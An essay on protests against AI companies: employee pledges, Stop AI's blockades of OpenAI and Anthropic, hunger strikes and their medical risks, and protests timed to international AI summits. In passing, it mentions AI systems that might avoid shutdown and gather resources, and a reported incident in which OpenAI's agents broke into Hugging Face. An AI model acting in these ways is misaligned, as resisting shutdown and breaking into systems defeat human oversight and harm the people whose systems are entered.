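In September, Trazzi asked AI company employees to join the march. According to Africanews, the protesters also called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs and push for international limits. A Thursday morning was a better time to reach employees than a Saturday, even if fewer marchers could come.

Employees can do things that protesters outside cannot, because they know whether the company is keeping its promises and it needs them to build the next model. Many were already willing to speak up. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces a count of the signatures on July's employee petition, with 546 at Anthropic, or 9.8 percent of staff, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind lab. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Signing also requires less of employees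 than the marchers asked of them, since the petition calls on Washington to act and nobody has to give up a job.

If one researcher resigns or one company pauses, others can carry on the work. Resignations may also leave the company with fewer people who worry about safety. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge that would commit employees to walk away from their work only if a minimum number at every frontier lab, in all countries, signed it. The first step would be to survey staff on whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what was stopping them.

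The pledge would protect people from quitting alone, but signatures would be public, so an employer could identify the first signers long before the pledge took effect. AI researchers might reasonably fear for their jobs after Google fired employees over the Nimbus sit-ins. Keeping the names secret until enough people had signed would lower that risk, although staff would then have to trust whoever held the list.

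## Blockades and office occupations

A blockade takes fewer people than a march, since a few people can block a door. Stop AI, which usually draws a few dozen people at most, has relied mainly on blockades since 2024. In 2026, students allied with QuitGPT tried an occupation, in which protesters enter a building and refuse to leave.

### OpenAI, 2024–2025

Stop AI held three blockades at OpenAI offices in September and October 2024, according to a notice the group published before a court date. On September 12, protesters blocked the road outside OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street in San Francisco. On September 24 and October 21, they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street. Prosecutors charged two of the group's co-founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, over the three actions.

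The group returned to Third Street on Saturday, February 22, 2025. It had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Golden Gate Xpress, a student newspaper, counted about 35 people. Reichstadter locked the front door with a steel chain through its handles, and he and others sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused to move. Police arrested three of the five people at the entrance, then cut the chain with bolt cutters.

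The protesters also wanted a federal investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide, a finding his parents dispute. Golden Gate Xpress devoted most of its report to Balaji and mentioned the protesters' fear of extinction only near the end.

In December 2025, Reichstadter announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI despite a judge's order to stay away. Police arrested him there the next day, and he was still in jail without bond a day later, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

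### The Washington occupation

On the afternoon of August 10, 2026, more than 30 students entered the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, where OpenAI has a lobbying office. They unfurled a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs accusing OpenAI of buying senators. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that police cleared the lobby after two hours. The article places the students in the building's lobby, although its headline suggests they got into OpenAI's own office. A police report lists 13 arrests for unlawful entry, the same number the Sunrise Movement gave.

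Sunrise and QuitGPT organized the occupation as one of many protests held that month in more than 20 states to urge politicians to "Dump Big Tech." The students objected to OpenAI's political influence, so a lobbying office was a logical place to protest.

### Anthropic's first day on the stock market

Stop AI and Ban RSI held separate protests outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on Thursday, November 19, 2026, when the company's shares began trading after the largest initial public offering in history. Anthropic had raised about $81 billion, UA.News reported. Stop AI had also protested there two days earlier, using a song to warn people to "kiss our privacy goodbye," according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026).

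Estimates of the San Francisco crowd range from about three dozen to more than 100, but they may describe different times of day. The low figure, which UA.News took from The Guardian, covers both groups at 11 a.m. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) and another local outlet's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) both reported more than 100. Pho added that the crowd had thinned greatly by the afternoon, so it probably peaked around midday.

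Several speakers at the Ban RSI rally had worked at the companies they were criticizing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said it made no difference whether people bought the shares. He wanted the company to lobby governments and work with its rivals toward a complete ban on recursive self-improvement, a capability he thought Anthropic might reach by 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, compared the project to something a comic-book supervillain would attempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, worried that a listed company would face more pressure to protect its lead.

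Anthropic agrees with the protesters about much of the danger. It warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and acknowledged that letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised would be unsafe. But Anthropic discussed policies to keep humans in control of the process, while Sydney von Arx of Ban RSI said AI systems should not create other AI systems at all. The evaluation group METR found in an independent report, cited by IBTimes UK, that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research, so a ban would have to specify how much AI assistance is allowed.

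Africanews reported that one of the rally's chants was "ASI [artificial superintelligence] is not a race, build it at a human pace." That would allow people to build ASI slowly, but Stop AI wants to forbid even slow development.

David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that raises awareness of AI risk, doubted that the protest would have much effect on Anthropic's employees. He thought some had "really drunk the Kool-Aid." Others may be easier to persuade, since hundreds had signed the July employee petition.

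Stop AI began its sit-in around noon. Dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway, and private security guards could not persuade them to leave, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). One protester, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, called the building a "crime scene" because she believed Anthropic was the company closest to recursive self-improvement. At about 2:30 p.m., police arrested four people, including Reichstadter. A police lieutenant said the four would each get a ticket and a court date and be released. Officers then lined up in front of the door while other Stop AI members walked around the building with signs.

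Police in New York also arrested four people that day at a separate blockade of Nasdaq's Times Square building. Socialist, climate and community groups had called a protest there for 9 a.m., according to MetroToday's Italian report *Anthropic debutta in Borsa, fuori dal Nasdaq scatta la protesta* (2026). One of the organizers was Planet Over Profit, which had blockaded Palantir's offices in 2025. After the opening bell ceremony, a smaller group jostled with security guards, sat down at the entrance and ignored several police warnings.

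The New York organizers wanted a freeze on what they called reckless AI development, but much of their case was about money. They accused Anthropic of feeding a speculative bubble that benefited the rich. Summer Omar, of New York Communities for Change, warned that index funds could invest workers' retirement savings in the company without the workers' knowledge. MetroToday pointed out that pension funds would not all buy the shares at once, since Anthropic still had to meet the criteria for the Russell stock indexes.

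### Stop AI's case for blockades

Stop AI's members say they are trying to physically stop AI development, not only draw attention to it. Before the group chained OpenAI's door in 2025, Kirchner told the crowd that they would put their bodies on the line to prevent the company from building AGI. Reichstadter claimed a right to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to people's lives.

The argument for a blockade depends on how soon the danger will arrive. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and joined the 2025 blockade, told KQED that the group saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. She asked what other people would do if they believed that. An election or a treaty could come too late. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away, or doubts it altogether, has much less reason to join a blockade.

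The group planned to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances and hoped more people would join each time. If police only moved the protesters or held them overnight, the protesters could soon return. If prosecutors took them to trial, a jury might acquit them, and the group hoped an acquittal would leave it legally free to continue.

A former appellate law clerk raised several practical objections to this plan:

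- The authorities often find it easier to release peaceful protesters than to try them, so there might never be a trial.
- An acquittal in a trial court generally does not bind other courts. Prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, and defendants generally cannot appeal a verdict in their favor, so a win would not reach the higher courts that set precedent. To get a binding ruling, the group would probably have to lose first and then appeal.
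- Even if blocking the door were not a crime, police could still remove the protesters. Many places also let property owners use reasonable force against trespassers.
- OpenAI could sue the protesters for damages.

One of the group's organizers replied that being moved by police was part of the process. The organizer had not considered a lawsuit, but thought it might be another chance to argue the case against OpenAI in public. The organizer also thought data centers would be harder to block than offices. The group was blocking office gates that the organizer believed opened onto a public sidewalk, but data centers would probably be on private land and have their own guards.

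The first objection was wrong, because prosecutors did bring the February 2025 blockade to trial. But the jury convicted Kaufmyn, whom the group had hoped to see acquitted, so the clerk's point that an acquittal might discourage similar prosecutions remains untested. Reichstadter's arrest in December 2025 showed that repeating blockades is also difficult because a judge can order a protester to stay away long before any verdict.

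### What the blockades achieved

Protesters can use a blockade to delay a company's work, get arrests into the news, put the dangers of AI before a jury, and show that they mean what they say.

The blockades caused very little delay. Stop AI chained the door of OpenAI's offices on a Saturday, when they were closed. The sit-in at Anthropic lasted about two and a half hours. Even if it had stopped every employee from working for that time, the company would have lost only about 0.1 percent of a 2,000-hour working year. The actual loss was surely smaller, since researchers can work elsewhere and data centers keep running. The New York sit-in did not stop Anthropic's shares from trading.

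Stop AI would need far more people to turn these interruptions into a real obstacle. About 20 members came to a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). If each blockade led to four arrests, and each arrest to a court order to stay away, a group of 20 would run out of people after five blockades.

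Arrests were more useful for getting into the news. On November 19, KQED and Pho both ran headlines about the arrests, even though the Ban RSI rally had better-known speakers. But the record share sale would have brought reporters to Anthropic anyway. Press interest could be slight on an ordinary day. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. Kaufmyn blamed this partly on having only a few days' notice of the court date.

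Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had gained attention around the world. He also credited them with leading to the subpoena that a member of the defense team served on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on stage in November 2025. The subpoena made national headlines, so the blockades may have earned more publicity through the court case than they did directly. The group made national news again a month later, when Kirchner disappeared after police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI.

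Kirchner and Reichstadter had a trial date in January 2025 for the 2024 blockades, but they were still awaiting trial that December. Stop AI promised that their trial would be the first time a jury was asked about the threat of extinction. The jurors who found Kaufmyn guilty in 2026 had to decide whether she had trespassed and interfered with a business, so their verdict can't be used to infer whether they thought AI was dangerous.

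The blockades probably did most to show that the protesters were sincere, because someone only pretending to fear extinction would be unlikely to risk jail. Kaufmyn said before her trial that she would accept the consequences, and AInauten's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message for OpenAI* reports that she later served a jail sentence. Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign. These sacrifices are stronger evidence of sincerity than the tickets police handed out at Anthropic. But sincere people can be wrong about how dangerous AI is, so their going to jail gives an executive who rejects their argument no new reason to believe it.

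## The hunger strike as a tactic against a future risk

Fasting outside an AI company can show the same sincerity as going to jail, and a person can do it alone without breaking the law. At least five people had tried it by early December 2026, three of them in September 2025, and none had got what they asked for.

### The fasts of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI ate nothing for 30 days after dinner on August 31, 2025, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. On September 1, he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He was 45 and had fasted publicly for 14 days in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County, Florida, to declare a climate emergency.

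The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists three demands. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, and to use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain why he believed he had the right to risk human lives. On the first day, Reichstadter gave the security guard in the lobby a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and planned to fast until Amodei agreed.

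Reichstadter was willing to settle for much less than he demanded. Wilkins quotes him in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* as saying that his goal was to "either stop work, or receive an explanation," and that Amodei owed him the explanation in person. Stopping work would have meant giving up Anthropic's main business, but Amodei could have ended the fast by talking to him.

Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down," he later told Gazetteer SF. In his closing statement, quoted by UnHerd, he also blamed "corrupt and inept governments" for protecting the companies.

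Michaël Trazzi began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters a few days after Reichstadter started his. He asked Demis Hassabis to commit DeepMind publicly to the conditional pause, which Trazzi later also demanded at the Stop the AI Race marches. The San Francisco Standard wrote that Reichstadter was asking for the same thing, but the demands it lists for him don't include that condition.

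Denys Sheremet traveled from Amsterdam and joined Trazzi on the third day. On the fourth, Trazzi told Dazed that he was hungry and that climbing stairs tired him, but that people's support had given him energy. He fainted a few days later and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors, after about a week without food.

Sheremet continued his fast. Six days in, a reporter listened to a video call in which Reichstadter coached him on what to take and told him the Bible story in which Abraham bargains with God to spare Sodom if it has ten righteous people. Reichstadter hoped to find "10 people of integrity at Anthropic." According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), Sheremet's fast ended before Reichstadter's, so it lasted a little over three weeks at most. DeepMind did not respond to either man during the strike, and Hassabis gave his noncommittal answer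 about a pause four months later.

### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

Elliot Callender, 22, began fasting outside Anthropic on November 23, 2026, four days after the company's shares started trading. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him the next day for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with Callender around a table of empty plates.

Callender published eight conditions and said that meeting any one of them would end his strike. The table below follows TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

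| Condition | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products | Anthropic |
| Anthropic stops all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty | Anthropic |
| Countries ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training | Governments |
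| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement at home | The governor or the president |
| Callender decides that his time is better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition | Callender |
| Someone produces a credible new framework for how agents make decisions | Researchers |
| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody in particular |
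| His health falls below limits he has set | Callender, who set the limits |

Anthropic could meet two of these conditions by itself, but only the warning would let it stay in business. It had already warned investors in its prospectus, so Callender was partly asking it to tell its customers the same thing more bluntly. The warning would also have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gather resources and avoid being shut down, and describe the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

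Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Callender was on the tenth day of his hunger strike on December 2. He planned to take his demand for a warning to OpenAI if Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Pho also saw a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

### How a fast puts pressure on a target

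The sociologist Michael Biggs argues that suffering can be useful to protesters, because onlookers can judge how strongly protesters feel by what they are willing to endure. He calls this communicative suffering. Most theories of protest treat suffering as something that discourages people from taking part.

Suppose onlookers think that half of the people who warn about extinction believe it. Suppose also that 1 in 100 sincere people would fast for 30 days, but only 1 in 10,000 of the others would. Someone who completes the fast is then 99 percent likely to be sincere. A one-day fast is much weaker evidence. If 10 in 100 sincere people and 5 in 100 of the others would do it, someone who completes it is only 67 percent likely to be sincere. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the length of a fast matters and why strikers count the days in public.

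How much onlookers learn about AI itself depends on what the striker knows. Trazzi had worked as an AI researcher, so his alarm was a little more informative than an ordinary citizen's. A fast by a current Anthropic researcher would be even more informative, because that person would have seen the company's models and safety work firsthand.

A fast also has a deadline, because a person who takes only water will eventually die. A company can ignore a petition for years, but the longer it ignores a hunger striker, the closer the striker comes to dying outside its door. This threat works only if the striker might really be willing to die. A skeptic who spoke to Trazzi before his strike told him that the game theory did not work. The skeptic argued that DeepMind should ignore Trazzi whether or not he was willing to die, and that his death would hurt his own cause, since he could do more for it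 alive.

The AI strikers have mostly given up the threat of death. Reichstadter stopped when his body began to fail, and Trazzi listened to his doctors. Callender said in advance that he would stop if his health fell below his limits. This was the sensible way to fast, but it also meant Anthropic knew it could wait for the strikers to stop.

But a company may also give in to avoid bad publicity, which a strike can create without anyone dying. Callender told Tom's Hardware that it would be "bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days." If each day of a strike costs a company $200,000 in lost goodwill and the striker will stop by day 40, waiting costs it at most $8 million. A warning label that drove away $5 million of business would be cheaper than waiting, but a halt to all research would cost far more. If granting the label encourages another striker who wins a concession of the same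 size, the total rises to $10 million, and waiting would have been cheaper. The risk of encouraging more strikes gives companies and governments a reason to refuse even small requests.

The striker also tries to make the target responsible for the suffering. Early Irish law formalized this. A person with a claim against someone of high rank could fast at that person's door, and the law penalized a defendant who ignored the fast. No law penalizes Anthropic for ignoring a hunger strike. Onlookers will blame the company only if they think it owed the striker something and could easily have provided it. Asking for a meeting was therefore a shrewd choice, because refusing to talk to a starving man looks worse than refusing to close a company.

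### What starvation does to the body

The table shows the rough course of a hunger strike for a healthy adult who drinks enough water and takes salts. Thin or sick people get into danger sooner.

| Time without food | Usual effects |
|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | The body uses up its stored sugar. Hunger is strongest. |
| Day 4 to the end of week 2 | The body burns mainly fat, a state called ketosis, and also breaks down muscle. Hunger often fades. Standing up can cause dizziness or fainting. |
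| Weeks 3–4 | Weakness, feeling cold, a slow pulse and low blood pressure. Without supplements, vitamin B1 can run out. |
| Weeks 5–6 | Problems with eye movement, severe dizziness and vomiting, which make it hard to keep water down. |
| After week 6 | Confusion, loss of sight or hearing, and failure of the heart or other organs. Death is likely within weeks. |

Ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in 1981, dying after 46 to 73 days, according to Common Dreams. Reichstadter stopped at about the point where lasting damage becomes a serious worry. Callender said he could fast for 40 days or more, which would take him into the weeks when a striker may no longer think clearly enough to decide whether to continue.

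A lack of vitamin B1 can cause Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome, a brain disorder that may permanently damage memory and balance. According to the European Court of Human Rights, a Turkish prisoner who began a hunger strike in June 2001 was diagnosed with the syndrome a few months later. He refused treatment, and doctors eventually treated him against his will. Reichstadter's vitamins would have lowered this risk if they included enough B1, but they could not replace the protein and energy he was losing.

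Eating again after a long fast can kill a hunger striker through what doctors call refeeding syndrome. The fast leaves the body short of phosphate, potassium and magnesium, even if blood tests look normal. A meal, especially one rich in sugar or starch, releases insulin, which moves these minerals from the blood into the cells. Their levels in the blood can then drop so far that the heart loses its rhythm or the breathing muscles fail. People who have eaten almost nothing for more than about ten days are at high risk, so doctors give them vitamin B1 before food, start them on small amounts and check their blood often. Reichstadter therefore still needed medical care on the day he ended his strike, and so would Callender if he stopped after day ten.

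The World Medical Association's Declaration of Malta sets out how doctors should treat hunger strikers. A doctor should speak to the striker in private, make sure he understands the consequences and is not acting under pressure, and then respect his refusal of food. The declaration says "forcible feeding is never ethically acceptable." Common Dreams notes that prisons in the United States force-feed strikers anyway as a matter of policy.

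The declaration is mainly about prisoners, but its concern with pressure also applies to public protests. A protester outside Anthropic is free to eat, but someone who posts a daily count to supporters may find it embarrassing to quit, and a striker who has come to admire another may not want to stop first. Trazzi handled this well by announcing that his strike was over, thanking his supporters and saying that the movement would continue.

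### Strikes in prison and fasts for the climate

Hunger strikes have the best chance when the target can grant the demand without anyone else's agreement and has a duty to keep the striker alive. It also helps if the public can see the harm at issue and the target can offer a partial concession. Prisoners usually have more of these advantages than people who fast in the street, because the state controls the conditions they complain about and is responsible if they die.

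The Irish prisoners of 1981 had nearly all of these advantages, but ten of them died before the strikers won anything. They wanted the British government to stop treating them as ordinary criminals, and their demands included the right to wear their own clothes and to refuse prison work. Voters elected one of them, Bobby Sands, to Parliament during his fast, and he died less than a month later. Margaret Thatcher's government refused to negotiate over political status. The strike collapsed in October after families began to authorize medical treatment for prisoners who had lost consciousness. Within days, the government let all prisoners in Northern Ireland wear their own clothes, and it met most of the other demands in practice over the following years. The strike also helped make Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army, a serious electoral force.

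Eight prisoners took part in the Prisoners for Palestine strike, which began in Britain on November 2, 2025. They were awaiting trial over alleged break-ins at a site owned by Elbit Systems, an Israeli weapons company, and at a Royal Air Force base. Their five demands were an end to censorship of their communications, immediate bail, a fair trial, an end to the ban on the group Palestine Action, and the closure of Elbit's British sites. The government could have relaxed its mail rules quickly, but bail was up to the courts, and closing a company's sites would have been a major political decision.

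David Lammy, the justice secretary, declined to meet the strikers' representatives, even after five of the prisoners had gone to hospital. Heba Muraisi told a friend that she was dying, then ended her strike in mid-January after 73 days. *The final days of the Palestine hunger strike* (Lawford, 2026) reports that Muraisi and Kamran Ahmed announced they would start eating again as Elbit failed to win a government contract worth £2 billion. The strikers wanted this outcome, but governments turn down bids for many reasons, and it is hard to know whether the strike was one of them. Umer Khalid, who had stopped in December after 13 days, later fasted again. He went to hospital after 17 days without food and three without water, according to Common Dreams.

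In late August 2021, four weeks before a national election, several young climate activists, none of them prisoners, camped near the German parliament in Berlin and refused food. They wanted the three leading candidates for chancellor to hold a public conversation with them before the vote. The candidates did not agree. By the end, two of the activists were also refusing water. The strike ended the day before the election, when Olaf Scholz promised a public discussion afterward. He won and held the discussion in November. It did not change German climate policy, but the activists went on to found Last Generation, which became famous for blocking roads.

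Wolfgang Metzeler-Kick, an engineer, began a second Berlin fast in March 2024, and others joined him. They wanted Scholz, by then chancellor, to state publicly that the climate crisis put the survival of human civilization in extreme danger. Scholz refused, and the last strikers ended their fast in June.

| Strike | Could the target grant the main demand alone? | Duty of care? | Smaller concession available | What the strikers got |
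|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1981 | Yes | Yes | Own clothes | Own clothes after ten deaths; most other demands over time |
| Berlin, 2021 | Yes | No | A later meeting | A public talk with Scholz |
| Berlin, 2024 | Yes | No | A milder statement | Nothing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Only in part; it could stop its own work but not the global race | No | A meeting | No reply |
| DeepMind, 2025 | Yes | No | A milder statement | No reply at the time |
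| Prisoners for Palestine, 2025–26 | Only in part; courts decide bail | Yes | Looser mail rules | An Elbit contract loss of uncertain cause |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, the warning | No | A shorter warning | Nothing by day ten |

The two Berlin fasts are the closest match for the AI strikes. Both were about a danger that lay mostly in the future, and both groups of strikers asked politicians to say something, which they could do at once. Timing may explain why only the first fast won a concession. In 2021, Scholz was days away from an election, and a death in central Berlin could have hurt his campaign. He could also easily put the meeting off until after the vote. Amodei and Hassabis faced no comparable date in September 2025.

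The harm is harder to see in the AI strikes than in the other strikes. A prisoner who starves over prison rules suffers in the prison itself, and Germans had seen floods kill more than 180 people a few weeks before the 2021 fast. Wilkins describes Reichstadter's strike as a way to embody the threat to life that AI companies pose. Reichstadter's body could represent that threat, but passersby had to accept his argument about AI before they could see the connection.

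The success rate of hunger strikes is hard to estimate. *Starving for Change*, by Scanlan, Stoll and Lumm, is the best-known attempt at a worldwide record and compiles cases from 1906 to 2004. Such records favor strikes that reporters noticed, and many fasts end after a few days without coverage. A success rate would also depend on what counts as success. The 2021 Berlin strikers won a conversation, which was a success if their goal was to be heard but not if it was to cut emissions. Because prisoners carried out so many of the recorded strikes, even an accurate rate would be little help in predicting the outcome of a fast outside a software company.

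### Coercion and self-harm

A common objection to hunger strikes is that they replace persuasion with emotional blackmail. The striker threatens only himself, but the target may feel forced to give in to save a life or avoid blame. The classic example is Mohandas Gandhi's fast in prison in September 1932 against a British plan to give separate electorates to the lowest castes, then called untouchables. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, wanted the separate electorates but gave them up within days in return for more reserved seats. Ambedkar had reason to fear that Hindus would take revenge on his community if Gandhi died. He later condemned the fast as a way of coercing people who were already powerless.

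Gandhi's fast was coercive because he was enormously popular and the people Ambedkar represented would have suffered if he had died. The AI strikers had no such power. Amodei ignored Reichstadter for 30 days, and nothing obvious happened to him or to Anthropic. The charge of coercion is also weaker against a striker who asks for an explanation, as Reichstadter did, than against one who demands that a company spend 80 percent of its revenue on a cause, because the target can give an explanation and still disagree.

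Even a weak form of coercion could be a bad way to make policy. If fasting worked, anyone willing to starve could use it, including someone who wanted AI companies to move faster. Reichstadter's defense is that the companies are already endangering him and his family without any right to. On that view, he was answering coercion with a much milder form of it. Whether this persuades people depends on how dangerous they think Anthropic's work is, and the fast cannot settle that question.

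People in the AI safety and effective altruism communities (the latter try to use evidence to find the most effective ways to do good) debated the 2025 strikes online, and some were hostile. One commenter struggled to tell legitimate protest from "delusional self-harm" and leaned toward the latter in Reichstadter's case. The commenter argued that a hunger strike can either make its target give in or draw public attention, but that Anthropic would clearly not give in and a strike over an obscure issue would mostly reach people who already agreed. The commenter concluded that the remaining purpose was to prove one's loyalty to other radicals. The commenter thought the harm to the striker and any imitators outweighed such small benefits, and reported the post about the strike to the forum's moderators.

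This argument contradicts the charge of blackmail, since a strike with no chance of moving Anthropic can hardly coerce it. The prediction about attention also looks too pessimistic, because national outlets covered the strikes. Another commenter had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 percent confident that they work, although many effective altruists assume otherwise. But this commenter thought hunger strikes were too different for that evidence to apply, and remained very uncertain about them.

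Before his own strike, Trazzi argued that a hunger strike could work less directly, because a person starving at the entrance would start debates among Anthropic's employees, many of whom care about safety. He later released a 22-minute documentary about the protest. By his own account, some DeepMind employees supported the protest internally, but employee support falls well short of a change in what the company does.

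There is more evidence for the worry about imitation. Trazzi started fasting within days of Reichstadter and said he was supporting him, and Sheremet then joined Trazzi. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had met Reichstadter about three months earlier, told The San Francisco Standard that she might fast too. At her age, a long fast would be much more dangerous. Each striker may have chosen freely, but people who publicize one fast should expect others to follow.

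Doctors who assess a hunger striker ask whether he understands what starvation will do to him and can weigh that against his goal. He can pass even if they disagree with his politics or he is wrong about AI, so calling the strikers delusional does not show that they were unable to choose. But a fear of extinction complicates the assessment. Someone who expects everyone to die within a few years may care less about permanent damage to his own health, and if he is wrong, he will have to live with that damage for decades.

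## Protests timed to summits and legislative votes

Climate activists fasting in Berlin in 2021 won a small concession the day before an election. AI activists have also tried to time their protests to political events, mostly the international AI summits that governments have held since 2023.

### Why activists wait for a summit

Reporters come to a summit whether or not there is a protest, and many can't get into the meetings, so they look for people to interview outside. Officials from the countries that would have to agree to a pause are at the summit, working on the same text. Protesters can ask them for something they could decide that week, which makes a clearer news story than general alarm about AI.

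For PauseAI, summits matter even more because it wants every country to pause at once. Its *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* says that "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit," because countries are locked in a race much like the companies'. It cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lasting toxic chemicals. But governments sent negotiators to write those treaties, while the AI summits last a few days and end in non-binding declarations, so delegates arrive without instructions to agree to a treaty.

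Diplomats usually settle most of a declaration before the leaders arrive, so a protest on the opening day is well timed for press coverage but too late to change much of the text.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

PauseAI's main goal in 2023 was to persuade one government to host a summit, and it points out that Britain announced one five weeks after PauseAI's first protest. This is weak evidence of influence, because the open letter calling for a pause and the lab heads' warning about extinction had both come out by then and were far more prominent than PauseAI's first small protests.

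Activists protested before and during the summit at Bletchley Park, north of London. Organizers planned protests for October 21, 2023, at seven locations in six countries, including San Francisco, The Hague, Melbourne and London's Parliament Square, according to *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. Other campaigners rented billboards in London, as *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) describes. On November 1, the summit's first day, PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park.

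PauseAI (2023) demanded an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development. It also asked companies to support a pause in principle, even if they felt unable to stop alone. This was close to the conditional pause that marchers demanded in 2026. Matt Clifford, who organized the summit for the prime minister, had already called a pause "premature" and said he did not expect "hard controls."

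The protesters could not get near the delegates. *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023) describes high metal fences, roadblocks, and police on foot, bikes and horses. Rowley could not get close either, and interviewed a protester and a passerby instead. Rowley gives no figure for the turnout.

The 28 countries at the summit and the European Union accepted part of the protesters' argument. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and the problem of keeping advanced AI under control. They planned research, safety testing and more summits, and also endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. PauseAI called the declaration an important first step but far from enough.

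PauseAI held its next coordinated protests on May 13, 2024, eight days before the summit in Seoul. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) reported protests in 13 countries, with about 20 people in London. If each country had drawn that many, the total would have been about 260, fewer than marched in London alone in February 2026. The London protesters stood outside the government's technology department, which would represent Britain in Seoul.

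The protesters wanted governments to freeze the development of new frontier models until companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations. Some also had other grievances. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told TIME that demand for her work had fallen since ChatGPT came out, although she mainly feared more dangerous future systems.

Governments and companies came closer to the protesters' demand at Seoul than at any other summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Whether a company had to stop depended on the danger of its own model, not on what its rivals did. The companies were to define the thresholds in consultation with governments and others, and nobody could penalize a company that broke its promise.

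Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Their statement, on the Australian government's page *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists a model's ability to evade human oversight among those risks. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration but is not named in this statement, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants a worldwide pause.

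The protests probably had little effect on these results, because sixteen companies on several continents are unlikely to have negotiated a joint promise in the eight days after May 13.

When government AI safety institutes met in San Francisco that November, PauseAI says it called a protest in London under the slogan "Come back from San Francisco with a treaty." The institutes mostly test models and share research, so they were even less able than the summit delegates to agree to a treaty.

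### Paris and New Delhi

The French hosts of the February 2025 summit gave more attention to investment, jobs and the public benefits of AI. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists 18 places where supporters planned to protest between February 7 and 11, from Paris and New York to Kinshasa and N'Djaména. The group asked delegates to make safety the focus of the summit, work on treaties and plan international bodies to enforce them. None of these requests mentioned a pause, though PauseAI still wanted one.

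Turnout is hard to establish. The sign-up page for one London protest, Baird and Miller's *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, lists seven people as going, but others may have come without registering. The two hosts accused France of giving in to lobbying and asked the British government to do better. In New York, the organizers hoped to persuade "the few influential individuals at this summit" to enforce AI safety, according to PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)*. Because the summit was in Paris, they needed press coverage to reach those individuals.

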